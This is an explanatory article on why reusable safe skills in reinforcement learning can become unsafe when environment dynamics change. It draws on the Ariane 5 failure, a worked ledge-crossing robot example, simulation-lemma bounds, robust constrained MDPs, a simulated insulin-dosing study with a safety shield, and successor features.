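# When reusable safe skills stop being safe because the environment changed

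## Reusable skills and the conditions that keep them safe

An AI agent that has learned a useful behaviour can store it and call it again in a later task, much as a programmer reuses a function from a library. The stored behaviour is a *skill*, and the collection the agent chooses from is its *skill library*. Reusing a skill spares the agent from learning it again, but a skill that was tested and found safe may need to be retested. The earlier result holds only while the world responds to the agent's actions as it did during the test. For example, a walking routine that was safe on a dry floor may not be safe on a wet one. Engineers met this problem in ordinary software long before agents had skill libraries, including in a 1996 rocket launch.

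### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that engineers had carried over almost unchanged from its predecessor, Ariane 4.

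The software ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One of its functions aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, a leftover from a feature that let the launch team restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The feature had proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

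The function computed a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 4's early flight path kept the horizontal bias well below that limit. Ariane 5 accelerated harder and flew a different path, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large to convert. The conversion raised an error and the processor shut down, as its specification required after any error. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

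The engineers had looked for this type of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the processor's workload under 80% and because they reasoned that these values either had physical limits or a large safety margin. That conclusion was right for Ariane 4. The project partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on the new flight path. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board said a ground test with simulated accelerometer signals would have exposed the fault. The remedies in *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, include switching the function off after lift-off and simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

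The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, compares this loss with four others and concludes that safe use in one environment is no evidence of safety in another. Taken literally, that is too strong. Ariane 4's flights were good evidence about any rocket whose horizontal velocity builds up as slowly as Ariane 4's, but they could not show whether Ariane 5 was such a rocket. Someone had to compare the two trajectories to find out. Leveson is still right that an engineer can judge a component safe only by working out its effects on the particular system around it.

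*Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe* (Leveson and Weiss, 2004) describes two similar cases. Satellite-navigation receivers had design faults that stayed hidden on aircraft, where a flight lasts minutes or hours, but could emerge on much longer space missions. The software error behind the deaths caused by the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine had been harmless in an earlier model, the Therac-20. In each case, safety depended on both the software and the environment it ran in, so a change to either could make the system unsafe.

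### A robot, a ledge and a cost limit

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring, has precise terms for this idea. The following example, including its numbers, is invented to illustrate them. A robot must reach a goal on the far side of a drop. It can walk 10 steps along a ledge, with a 0.001 chance of falling on each step, or take a 30-step detour on which it cannot fall.

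A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the robot's position. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as stepping forward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of reaching each possible next state after taking an action in the current one. A step along the ledge takes the robot to the next position with probability 0.999 and to the bottom of the drop with probability 0.001. The *reward* is a number that scores how well the agent does the task, and here it favours the shorter route. The states, actions, dynamics and reward, together with a rule for where the agent starts, make up a Markov decision process, the standard formalism that *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present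 state and action.

A reward for arriving quickly may take no account of danger. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a separate number, the *cost*, which counts unsafe events. The robot incurs a cost of 1 if it falls and 0 otherwise. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is the problem of finding the policy that earns the most reward while its expected cost stays under a limit. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual form, which with one addition reads:

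$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, R the reward, C the cost and d the cost limit; s and a are the state and action at time t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later events less weight. Kwon and colleagues write only π beside the expectation sign, as is natural when the dynamics never change. The formula here adds p, for the dynamics, because the expected cost depends on both the policy and the dynamics. This formulation is among the most popular in the field, according to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), partly because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward.

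For the robot the sum is short. It can fall at most once per crossing, so without discounting (γ = 1) its expected cost is simply its probability of falling, an identity that *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses in a proof. To cross safely the robot must stay on the ledge ten times in a row, which leaves a risk of

$$1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 1.0\%$$

Suppose the limit is 2% per crossing. The ledge passes, and it is the better choice because it is shorter than the detour. The robot stores the ledge walk as a skill.

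Then the ledge ices over and the chance of falling rises to 0.02 per step. The same ten steps now carry a risk of

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18.3\%$$

which is about nine times the limit. The stored policy is identical, as are the goal, the cost of a fall and the 2% limit. The detour has become the only acceptable route.

The ledge walk stays within its limit of 2% risk per crossing only if the chance of falling on each step is no more than about 0.00202. This requirement is a *safety precondition*, meaning a condition on the state or the environment that must hold for a skill to stay within its safety limit. The original slip rate could have doubled without exceeding the limit, but the ice multiplied it by twenty. A precondition may also concern the state alone, for instance that the robot starts from the near end of the ledge with both feet on it.

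The robot's 2% limit applies to every crossing it begins, so the robot can't meet it by averaging risky crossings with safe ones. A CMDP limits an average, so it would allow a robot to choose at random, taking the icy ledge one time in ten and the detour otherwise. The average risk would be 1.8%, but the robot would still face the full 18.3% whenever it took the ledge. For reasons like this, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) distinguishes a budget for cumulative cost from a hard rule that excludes particular actions in particular states.

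### Which part of the problem has changed

The icing of the ledge is a *dynamics shift*, a change in the dynamics between the time an agent learned a skill, or someone checked it, and the time the agent uses it. The simplest case is when engineers train a robot in simulation and then use it in the real world. In *SPiDR* (2025), a method for that transfer, the simulated and real environments have the same states, actions, rewards and costs, and differ only in their dynamics. The policy must meet the cost limit in the real environment without training there.

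Other changes can also spoil a stored skill, and they call for different repairs. The zero-shot generalisation survey sorts examples from driving by the part of the decision process they affect. A new destination changes the reward, different weather or lighting changes what the car observes, and a different road surface changes the dynamics. (In the survey, "CMDP" stands for *contextual* Markov decision process, a family of related environments.) *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) uses a similar scheme with four variable parts, namely starting states, dynamics, rewards and observations. That list omits safety cost, but Tomashevskiy's formulation lets the dynamics, the reward and the cost each vary with the operating conditions.

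For the robot, a changed task would mean that the goal has moved. The ledge walk would be as safe as before, but it might lead to the wrong place. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, calls coping with a new reward "task generalisation" and coping with new dynamics "dynamics generalisation". A dirty camera lens would change the robot's observations. The ledge would be no more slippery, but the robot might misjudge its position and step off the edge. If the robot's owner cut the risk limit from 2% to 0.5%, the safety rule would change, and the ledge would fail the new limit because its risk is still 1.0%.

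Only some of these changes make the stored information false. When the owner tightens the limit, the robot's estimate of a 1.0% risk is still correct, and the robot can rule out the ledge by comparing that estimate with the new limit. When ice forms on the ledge, the estimate becomes wrong. The ledge still passes the comparison, because the robot is using a risk it estimated for the ledge without ice. The robot needs new information about the world to discover the error.

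How much the dynamics have changed also matters. In one of Jeen's experiments, simulated walking machines train with their mass and damping (the resistance to motion) set to 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual values. Jeen then tests them at 1.0 times, between the training conditions, and at 2.0 times, outside them. Success at 1.0 would be weak evidence of success at 2.0. The Ariane engineers faced the harder case, because the horizontal velocity was outside the range recorded for Ariane 4.

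The boundaries between these changes depend partly on how the safety rule is written. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) treats avoiding collisions as a driving agent's lasting goal and measures safety as the gap to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed. If the formula for that distance suits dry roads, a car on ice can obey it and still crash. This is only a dynamics shift if the cost counts collisions, but if the cost counts gaps that are too short, the rule is also out of date. The robot's cost counts falls, so the ice changes its dynamics but not its safety rule. Ariane 5 was a mixed case, since the harder acceleration was a change in the rocket's dynamics while the new flight path was partly a new task.

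Safe reinforcement learning methods generally assume a fixed environment, according to the review of the field in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026). When that assumption fails, policies can become unsafe. Kwon and colleagues trained insulin-dosing policies on some simulated patients and tested them on others, and policies that had met their safety constraints in training frequently violated those constraints on the new patients.

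### Three kinds of stored skill

The skills in an agent's library can take several forms. *Successor features* predict how much of certain chosen features, such as distance covered or time spent near an edge, a policy will accumulate, so the agent can re-score the policy for a new task without learning from scratch. *Options* are short control routines, such as crossing a room or opening a door, that an agent can start as single units and string together into longer behaviour. *Software skills* are scripts, workflows or instruction files that a language-model agent saves and reuses to operate software. For these skills, the dynamics are how a program or website responds to a command or click.

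## How changed dynamics undo a safety guarantee

Whatever form a stored skill takes, an agent or its engineers estimated the skill's expected cost under the old dynamics. The possible error in that estimate depends on how much the dynamics have changed and how long the skill runs. The standard bound on this error is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 for agents that judge a policy with an imperfect model of their environment. The lemma applies to a stored skill after the dynamics change because the old environment is then an imperfect model of the new one.

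### From changed probabilities to changed cost

When a policy stays fixed but the dynamics change from p to q, the probabilities of the possible next states can change. The *L1 distance* between p and q at a given state is the sum of the absolute changes in these probabilities. On the robot's ledge, ice raises the chance of a fall at each step from 0.001 to 0.02 and lowers the chance of success by the same 0.019, so the L1 distance is 0.038. Half of that, 0.019, is the probability that has moved from success to a fall.

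Suppose that the L1 distance is at most ε in every state and that each step costs between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ, the total expected cost can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Write V_p(s) and V_q(s) for the policy's expected cost from state s under the old and new dynamics. The policy pays the same expected cost on the first step in both cases, so any difference comes from what follows:

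$$V_q(s)-V_p(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[q(s'|s)-p(s'|s)\big]V_q(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s)\big[V_q(s')-V_p(s')\big]$$

The first sum is the effect of landing in different states. At most ε/2 of the probability has moved, and moving it from the cheapest state to the most expensive one adds at most 1/(1 − γ) per unit. The second sum is whatever gap already exists at the next state. If D is the largest gap in any state, then

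$$D \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}+\gamma D, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad D \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a single error can cause harm long afterwards, and the other because an error can occur at any step.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 99, and the highest possible cost is 100. A skill whose expected cost was 1 before the change could now have any expected cost up to 100, so the bound rules out nothing. Yet the change is small, since ε = 0.02 means that only one percentage point of probability has moved at each step.

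Part of the trouble is the algebra. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the derivation lets the new dynamics misplace a fresh ε/2 of the probability at every step, and after enough steps this adds up to more than all the probability there is. They track instead how much the two distributions still overlap. At least 1 − ε/2 of the overlap survives each step, which leads to

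$$D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

For the same numbers this gives about 49.7 instead of 99. No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this one exactly. In terms of cost, an agent that used to stay in a harmless state forever now has a 1% chance per step of slipping into a state that incurs a cost of 1 on every later step. Its expected cost goes from 0 to 49.7. A small change in the dynamics can therefore add a large cost over a long run, and a better proof won't rule that out. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that people who build simulators should look for gains in how the simulator learns, not in tighter analysis.

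### Why short skills get useful bounds

The ledge walk lasts 10 steps, and its total cost can't exceed 1. At each step, the ice shifts at most 0.019 of the probability to different outcomes than on the dry ledge. Over 10 steps this adds up to at most 10 × 0.019 = 0.19, so the risk of falling can rise by at most 19 percentage points. The true rise, from 1.0% to 18.3%, is 17.3 points. The overlap argument gives a tighter bound of 1 − 0.981¹⁰, or about 17.5 points.

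If a skill can incur a cost on every step, the bound grows faster. For a skill of H steps without discounting, Lobel and Parr give the standard limit on the change as εH(H − 1)/4. With ε = 0.02 again:

| Steps in the skill | Largest change in expected cost | Highest possible cost | Change as a share of the highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 10 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 12.25 | 50 | 24.5% |
| 100 | 49.5 | 100 | 49.5% |
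| 200 | 199 | 200 | 99.5% |

A short skill has fewer chances to go off course and less time left in which to pay for it.

A bound this close to the exact value can also be used in reverse to set a safety precondition. On the dry ledge, the robot's risk was about one percentage point below its limit. Spread over 10 steps, that margin allows the chance of falling to rise by 0.001 per step, to about 0.0020. The exact threshold was 0.00202, so the bound is only slightly stricter than necessary. The same calculation works for skills whose exact risk is too complicated to write down.

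The bound covers one run of one skill. When an agent chains ten short skills, the combined behaviour is long again, and the allowances for each skill add up. An earlier skill may also leave the agent in a state from which the next one has never started.

For machines that move through continuous space, the L1 distance can give a small error the same value as a large one. If a worn motor always moves an arm one millimetre too far, the old and new positions never coincide, and the L1 distance takes its maximum value, 2. *SPiDR* uses the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance that the probability has to travel, so a one-millimetre error gives a distance of one millimetre. In its bound, the real-world cost is at most the average cost in simulation plus a penalty. The penalty is the Wasserstein distance times a measure of how sharply future cost varies between neighbouring states,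 averaged over the states and actions that the policy reaches in simulation, so errors elsewhere add nothing. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) has a similar bound, in which the deployed cost is at most the training limit plus a constant times the error in the estimated dynamics.

### Planning for a range of dynamics

These bounds all assume that the size of the change is known, but an agent rarely knows it in advance. The alternative is to decide beforehand which changes a skill must handle. An *uncertainty set* is the range of possible dynamics that a policy is made robust against. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes one way to build this set from data. It includes every transition probability within some distance of the observed frequency, and the distance is larger where there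 are fewer observations. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) similarly uses a ball of fixed radius around a reference model.

The planner then looks for a policy that does well under the worst dynamics in the set. Grand-Clément presents this as a game against an adversary who sees the policy and picks the dynamics. With a cost limit, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tC(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

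where 𝒫 is the uncertainty set. The limit has to hold for every member of the set, a requirement that *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) extends to several constraints at once. Researchers have applied the same idea to options and to successor features.

Suppose the uncertainty set for the ledge contains every chance of falling up to 0.002 per step. The worst case is then a 1.98% risk, and the robot may take the ledge. If the set extends to 0.005, the worst case is 4.9% and the robot must take the detour every time. On a dry day, it walks 20 extra steps to avoid a 1.0% risk. The smaller set avoids those extra steps but gives no protection against ice, which lies far outside it. Someone has to choose the size of the set without being able to calculate whether the next change will fall inside it.

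The cost limit also makes the calculation harder. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, 2025) explains that the worst dynamics for the reward and for the cost may differ. A headwind might slow the robot down while a tailwind pushes it off the ledge. The planner must guard against both, although they can't both occur on the same crossing, and the usual methods for ordinary CMDPs no longer apply.

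Some of the reward lost to robustness comes from committing to one fixed response. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The best policy that ignores the past picks at random and is right half the time. A policy that remembers its first result can choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.99, the random policy earns about 24.9 and the policy with memory about 49.3, against the same uncertainty set. An agent that can find out which dynamics it faces doesn't have to give up reward to guard against all the others. A wrong first guess loses only one reward here, but on a ledge it could mean a fall.

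### Eight algorithms and thirty virtual patients

The diabetes experiments by Kwon and colleagues measured how much safety a policy loses when only the dynamics change. Their simulator uses differential equations to model how meals, insulin and exercise affect blood glucose, and is based on a family of models that US regulators accept for simulated trials. Every five simulated minutes, the policy recommends a dose of insulin and an amount of carbohydrate. Its input is 14 numbers, including a noisy glucose reading and the amount of insulin still active in the body. The input doesn't include the patient's insulin sensitivity or rate of absorption, which are *hidden parameters*, unobserved quantities that determine the dynamics.

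The 30 virtual patients are ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each appears in three conditions: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. The simulated type 1 patients make no insulin, and the type 2 patients make some but respond to it weakly.

Kwon and colleagues tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Some, such as PPO-Lag, penalize the policy's cost with a weight that adjusts during training. Others, such as CPO, restrict each update so that the estimated cost stays within the limit. For every combination of age group and condition, each algorithm trained on one patient for 5 million steps in one-day episodes. The researchers then ran the policies, without retraining, on the nine other patients in the age group for seven simulated days.

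The main measure is *time in range*, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The first two columns of figures below show it for the training patients and the unseen patients. The last three show how much it changes, in percentage points, when a shield filters the policy's actions.

| Algorithm | Training patients | Unseen patients | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
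|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

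PCPO failed during training, so its results can't be used to judge how it would perform on new patients. The other seven algorithms kept glucose in range more than 80% of the time on the training patients but less than 78% on the unseen ones, a loss of 8 to 13 percentage points. The risk index, which gives extra weight to dangerous extremes, was under 5 for all seven in training and above 5.7 for all seven on the unseen patients. The algorithms enforce their limits in quite different ways but lost similar amounts, which suggests that the weakness comes from something they share, which is that each enforced its limit for only one body.

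Kwon and colleagues chose these clinical measures over the cost used to train the algorithms. The figures therefore show that patients were less safe, but not how far each policy exceeded its formal cost limit.

### What the shield recovered

A *shield* is a run-time filter that blocks or discourages actions it predicts to be unsafe. This one uses a learned model that forecasts glucose up to two hours ahead and adjusts to each patient using recent readings. The shield takes the policy's highest-rated insulin doses, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts the result. If predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, the shield marks the action as risky.

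The shield subtracts a fixed penalty of 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of the action's probability and rescales the probabilities, so the policy can still choose the action. If a policy picks a risky dose 99% of the time and a safe one 1% of the time, it still picks the risky dose 40% of the time after a penalty of 5, and about 0.4% of the time after a penalty of 10. The protection depends on how strongly the original policy preferred the wrong action, which helps explain why the shield did so little for PCPO.

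The predictive check also pauses while glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small amounts of noise in that range had made the shield overreact and repeatedly recommend rescue carbohydrates. The range includes 70 mg/dL, the clinical threshold for low glucose, so the shield doesn't use its forecast to protect a patient whose glucose is 75 and falling. Other rules cover some of this gap. The simulator refuses any insulin dose when the reading is below 70, with or without a shield, and below 60 the shield switches to a fixed emergency rule that favours carbohydrate and discourages insulin.

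Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast overestimates glucose by no more than a given margin with probability 1 − α, then an action that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with at least that probability. The margin in use is 10 mg/dL, the difference between 80 and 70. On data held out from the model's training, the average forecast error was only 2.8. In a separate test on unseen data, it ranged from 8.1 for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30.0 for children with type 1, and it was above 10 in five of the nine groups. The theorem is still true for those groups, but its condition probably fails too often for the guarantee to mean much. The theorem also doesn't cover the risky actions that the policy still takes after a penalty.

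The shield still helped. Excluding PCPO, the average gain across algorithms and conditions was about 6 points, compared with an average loss of about 10 points on the unseen patients. The gains of 13 to 14 points highlighted in the paper's abstract come from CPO and PPO-Lag in type 2 diabetes with a pump. Without a pump, the shield increased time in range for three algorithms but also made glucose more variable, which the researchers attribute to sudden rises after rescue meals.

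The study also tested a simpler shield with fixed rules, modelled on commercial pumps, which stops insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. In type 1 diabetes, this usually made overall control worse. With PPO-Lag, the rate of high-glucose events rose from 2.0% to 14.2%. But for all eight algorithms in type 1, the fixed rules left fewer low-glucose events than the predictive shield. With CPO, the rate of low-glucose events fell from 12.4% to 1.8% under the fixed rules and to 5.5% under the predictive shield. Low glucose is the more acute danger, so which shield is safer depends on the relative weight given to low and high glucose.

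### What a simulator can establish

In a simulator, researchers can change only a patient's insulin sensitivity, so they know what caused the loss of safety. They can also let a policy fail without hurting anyone. The diabetes study is therefore good evidence that a policy can meet its safety targets for one patient and miss them for another.

The study is much weaker evidence about how often this would happen in a clinic. The size of the loss depends on how the 30 virtual patients differ from one another. Training on a single patient is also a severe test, which the researchers chose because data on individual patients are often scarce. Training on several might shrink the gap. The forecasting model also learned from data produced by the same simulator, so the shield was never tested on a patient whose body didn't follow the simulator's equations. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced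 meals or acute stress could invalidate its forecasts. In their main experiments, patients follow every recommendation. When simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations, time in range under the shield fell from 86% to 77% for CRPO, but only from 83% to 81% for CPO.

*SPiDR* tested policies trained in simulation on two real robots. A common way to prepare a robot for the real world is *domain randomization*, which trains it across many simulators with randomly varied physics. The policy then meets its cost limit on average across the simulators, but it can exceed the limit in some of them. For example, suppose the chance of a fall per step is 0.0005 on half the simulated ledges and 0.003 on the other half. The average risk per crossing is about 1.7%, which is within the 2% limit, but the risk on the more dangerous ledges is 3.0%. *SPiDR* adds a penalty to the cost wherever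 the simulators make different predictions about what happens next. Its policies met their limits on both robots, while plain domain randomization often failed to. However, the penalty can make a policy avoid places that are uncertain in simulation but safe in reality. Comparing simulators is also a poor way to detect an error that they all share.

When conditions change while an agent is acting, its policy is most exposed before it has adapted. A stored skill that doesn't learn can't adapt, so it stays exposed until something replaces or stops it. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) trained a simulated car to merge into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness kept switching, and counted violations in short windows after each switch. Tightening the limits when a large change was forecast reduced violations mainly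 in those windows. The traffic switched every two steps on average, far faster than most real conditions change. In the related study of forecasted constraints, Tomashevskiy found fewer collisions at intensities of change outside the training range, and generally on unfamiliar road layouts too.

The broadest comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 robust methods, including SPiDR, under 273 combinations of disturbances and scored safety separately from task performance. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew. Methods also did not reliably work best on the type of change they were designed for, so an engineer who picks one described as handling changed dynamics still has to test it on the specific change involved.

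## Successor features under changed dynamics

Successor features separate predictions of what will happen if an agent follows a stored policy from a short list of weights that set how much the current task rewards or penalizes those events. A new task changes only the weights. The predictions depend on the environment's dynamics, and changing the weights does not update them when those dynamics change.

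### Re-scoring a skill for a new task

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, begin with an assumption about the reward. A short list of features, φ, describes each transition from a state s to a next state s′ under an action a, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features:

$$r(s,a,s')=\phi(s,a,s')^\top w$$

The weights w define the task. The assumption is mild in principle, because the reward itself may serve as one of the features.

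The *action value* Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\phi_{t+k+1}\,\Big|\,s_t=s,a_t=a\Big]^\top w=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

The vector ψ holds the successor features, one expected discounted total for each feature. An agent can learn it in the same way as an ordinary value, from the relation between one state and the next:

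$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big[\phi(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

The dynamics p appear in this equation and the weights don't.

The robot at the ledge has three features: arrivals at the goal, steps and falls. Their weights are 10, −0.1 and −50, with no discounting because each crossing ends. On the dry ledge, the robot arrives with probability 0.990, falls with probability 0.010 and takes 9.96 steps on average (below 10 because a fall ends the walk early). On the detour, it always reaches the goal in 30 steps.

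| Skill | Arrivals | Steps | Falls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge, as stored on a dry day | 0.990 | 9.96 | 0.010 | 8.4 |
| Detour | 1 | 30 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Ledge, true values on ice | 0.817 | 9.15 | 0.183 | −1.9 |

Now suppose the robot has to carry something fragile, and its owner changes the weight on a fall to −300. The ledge's score drops to 5.9 while the detour's stays at 7.0, so the robot switches to the detour without first having to walk either route.

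### Choosing among stored skills

*Generalized policy improvement* (GPI) turns these scores into behaviour. In each state, the agent estimates the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest estimate:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\max_i \tilde Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The tilde marks an estimate. The agent can switch policies partway through a task, so if one policy is good in the first room and another in the second, GPI can do better than either. Barreto and colleagues prove that if no estimate is wrong by more than ε, then

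$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ge\max_iQ^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

If the estimates are exact, an agent that takes the best action and then sticks to the stored policy behind it earns exactly the highest stored value. If it instead chooses again in the next state, it does at least as well, and the same holds in every later state.

Their second theorem compares GPI with the best possible policy for the new task. With w for the new weights, w_j for those of stored task j, and φ_max for the largest size of the feature vector, the loss is at most

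$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\|w-w_j\|+\varepsilon\Big)$$

An agent should therefore do well on a new task if it has already solved a similar one. One stored task with similar weights is enough to keep the first term small, but the second term depends on ε, which covers every stored estimate.

In one experiment, an agent collected objects in four rooms while the objects' rewards changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks. Its average return was more than double that of the better of two competing methods. In another, a simulated arm that trained on four of twelve targets also improved on the other eight. The physics stayed the same throughout both experiments.

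### The step that needs shared dynamics

Barreto and colleagues define their family of tasks with a single set of transition dynamics, p, so the tasks differ only in their reward weights. The agent relies on this assumption when it multiplies a stored ψ by new weights and treats the result as the old policy's value in the new task. The stored ψ is an expectation under the dynamics in which the agent learned it. If those dynamics have changed, the product still gives the policy's value under the old dynamics, which may differ from its value under the new ones.

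When the ledge is icy, the robot's table still lists 0.010 falls for it. The robot therefore scores the ledge at 8.4, above the alternative's 7.0, and walks out onto the ice, where its true expected score is −1.9. Choosing again at each step doesn't help, because the stored score rises as the robot gets closer to the goal, reaching 8.6 after one safe step.

The first GPI theorem still holds on ice. Its ε measures the gap between the stored estimates and the true values in the environment where the agent is acting, and for the ledge that gap is now 10.3. With the discount factor of 0.95 from the four-room experiment, the theorem multiplies the gap by 40. It would then guarantee only that the agent scores no more than about 400 points below the best stored skill, although no crossing in this example can score below −51.

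The proof of the second theorem uses shared dynamics more directly. It compares the values of two tasks by subtracting one recursion from the other. Both recursions contain the same p, so only a difference in immediate reward and a discounted difference in later value remain. If the dynamics had changed from p to q, the subtraction would leave a third term for the effect of landing in different states, as in the simulation lemma.

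The owner could make the robot take the detour again by raising the penalty per fall to more than about 191 points. But the robot would then avoid the ledge on dry days too, because the weights contain no information about whether there is ice.

Barreto and colleagues note that when either the dynamics or the reward changes, an agent has to relearn only the corresponding part. They also warn that an overestimated value can decide which action GPI takes, so their algorithm keeps updating the successor features behind each chosen action. This would eventually correct the ledge's score, but the robot would have to fall to learn that falls have become more common. On average, its first fall would come on the fifth or sixth crossing.

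They also suggest detecting a new task by watching for errors in the predicted reward. That check can't detect the ice, because the predicted reward is still correct given what happened. When the robot slips, the features record one step and one fall, the weights give a predicted reward of −50.1, and the robot receives −50.1. The error is in the predicted frequency of falls, so a check has to compare predicted and actual next states.

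### Treating old features as noisy measurements

*A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to relax the assumption that the dynamics stay the same. It combines successor features from an old environment with data from the new one, treating the old features as noisy measurements of the new ones. The method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function from scattered measurements and gives the uncertainty of the estimate at each point.

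Measurements from the new environment have a noise variance of σ², and those from the old one have σ² + σ_S². The extra σ_S² represents how different the two environments might be. In the maze and pole experiments, σ² was 0.01 and σ_S² was 0.1, so one new measurement had as much weight as eleven old ones. Where the agent has no new measurements nearby, it keeps the old values.

The accompanying bound on the lost reward includes a term for the difference in dynamics and another for the uncertainty of the Gaussian process, which shrinks towards zero as the agent gathers data in the new environment. Someone still has to choose σ_S² beforehand, as with the size of an uncertainty set. The model also assumes that the errors in old measurements are independent. That assumption fails on ice, which makes the stored features too optimistic at every position on the ledge, and averaging many measurements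 doesn't remove this shared bias.

Each method had 1,000 steps to adapt and then ran without further learning. The new method earned more reward than the two other methods in all three environments. The clearest test of changed dynamics was a pole-balancing task in which the pole grew from 0.5 to 3 metres. Another test used a grid where 5% random noise affected the agent's movements and a new square ended the episode with a penalty. The maze is weaker evidence because moving its obstacles changed mainly the reward, since the agent could walk through them for a penalty of 50.

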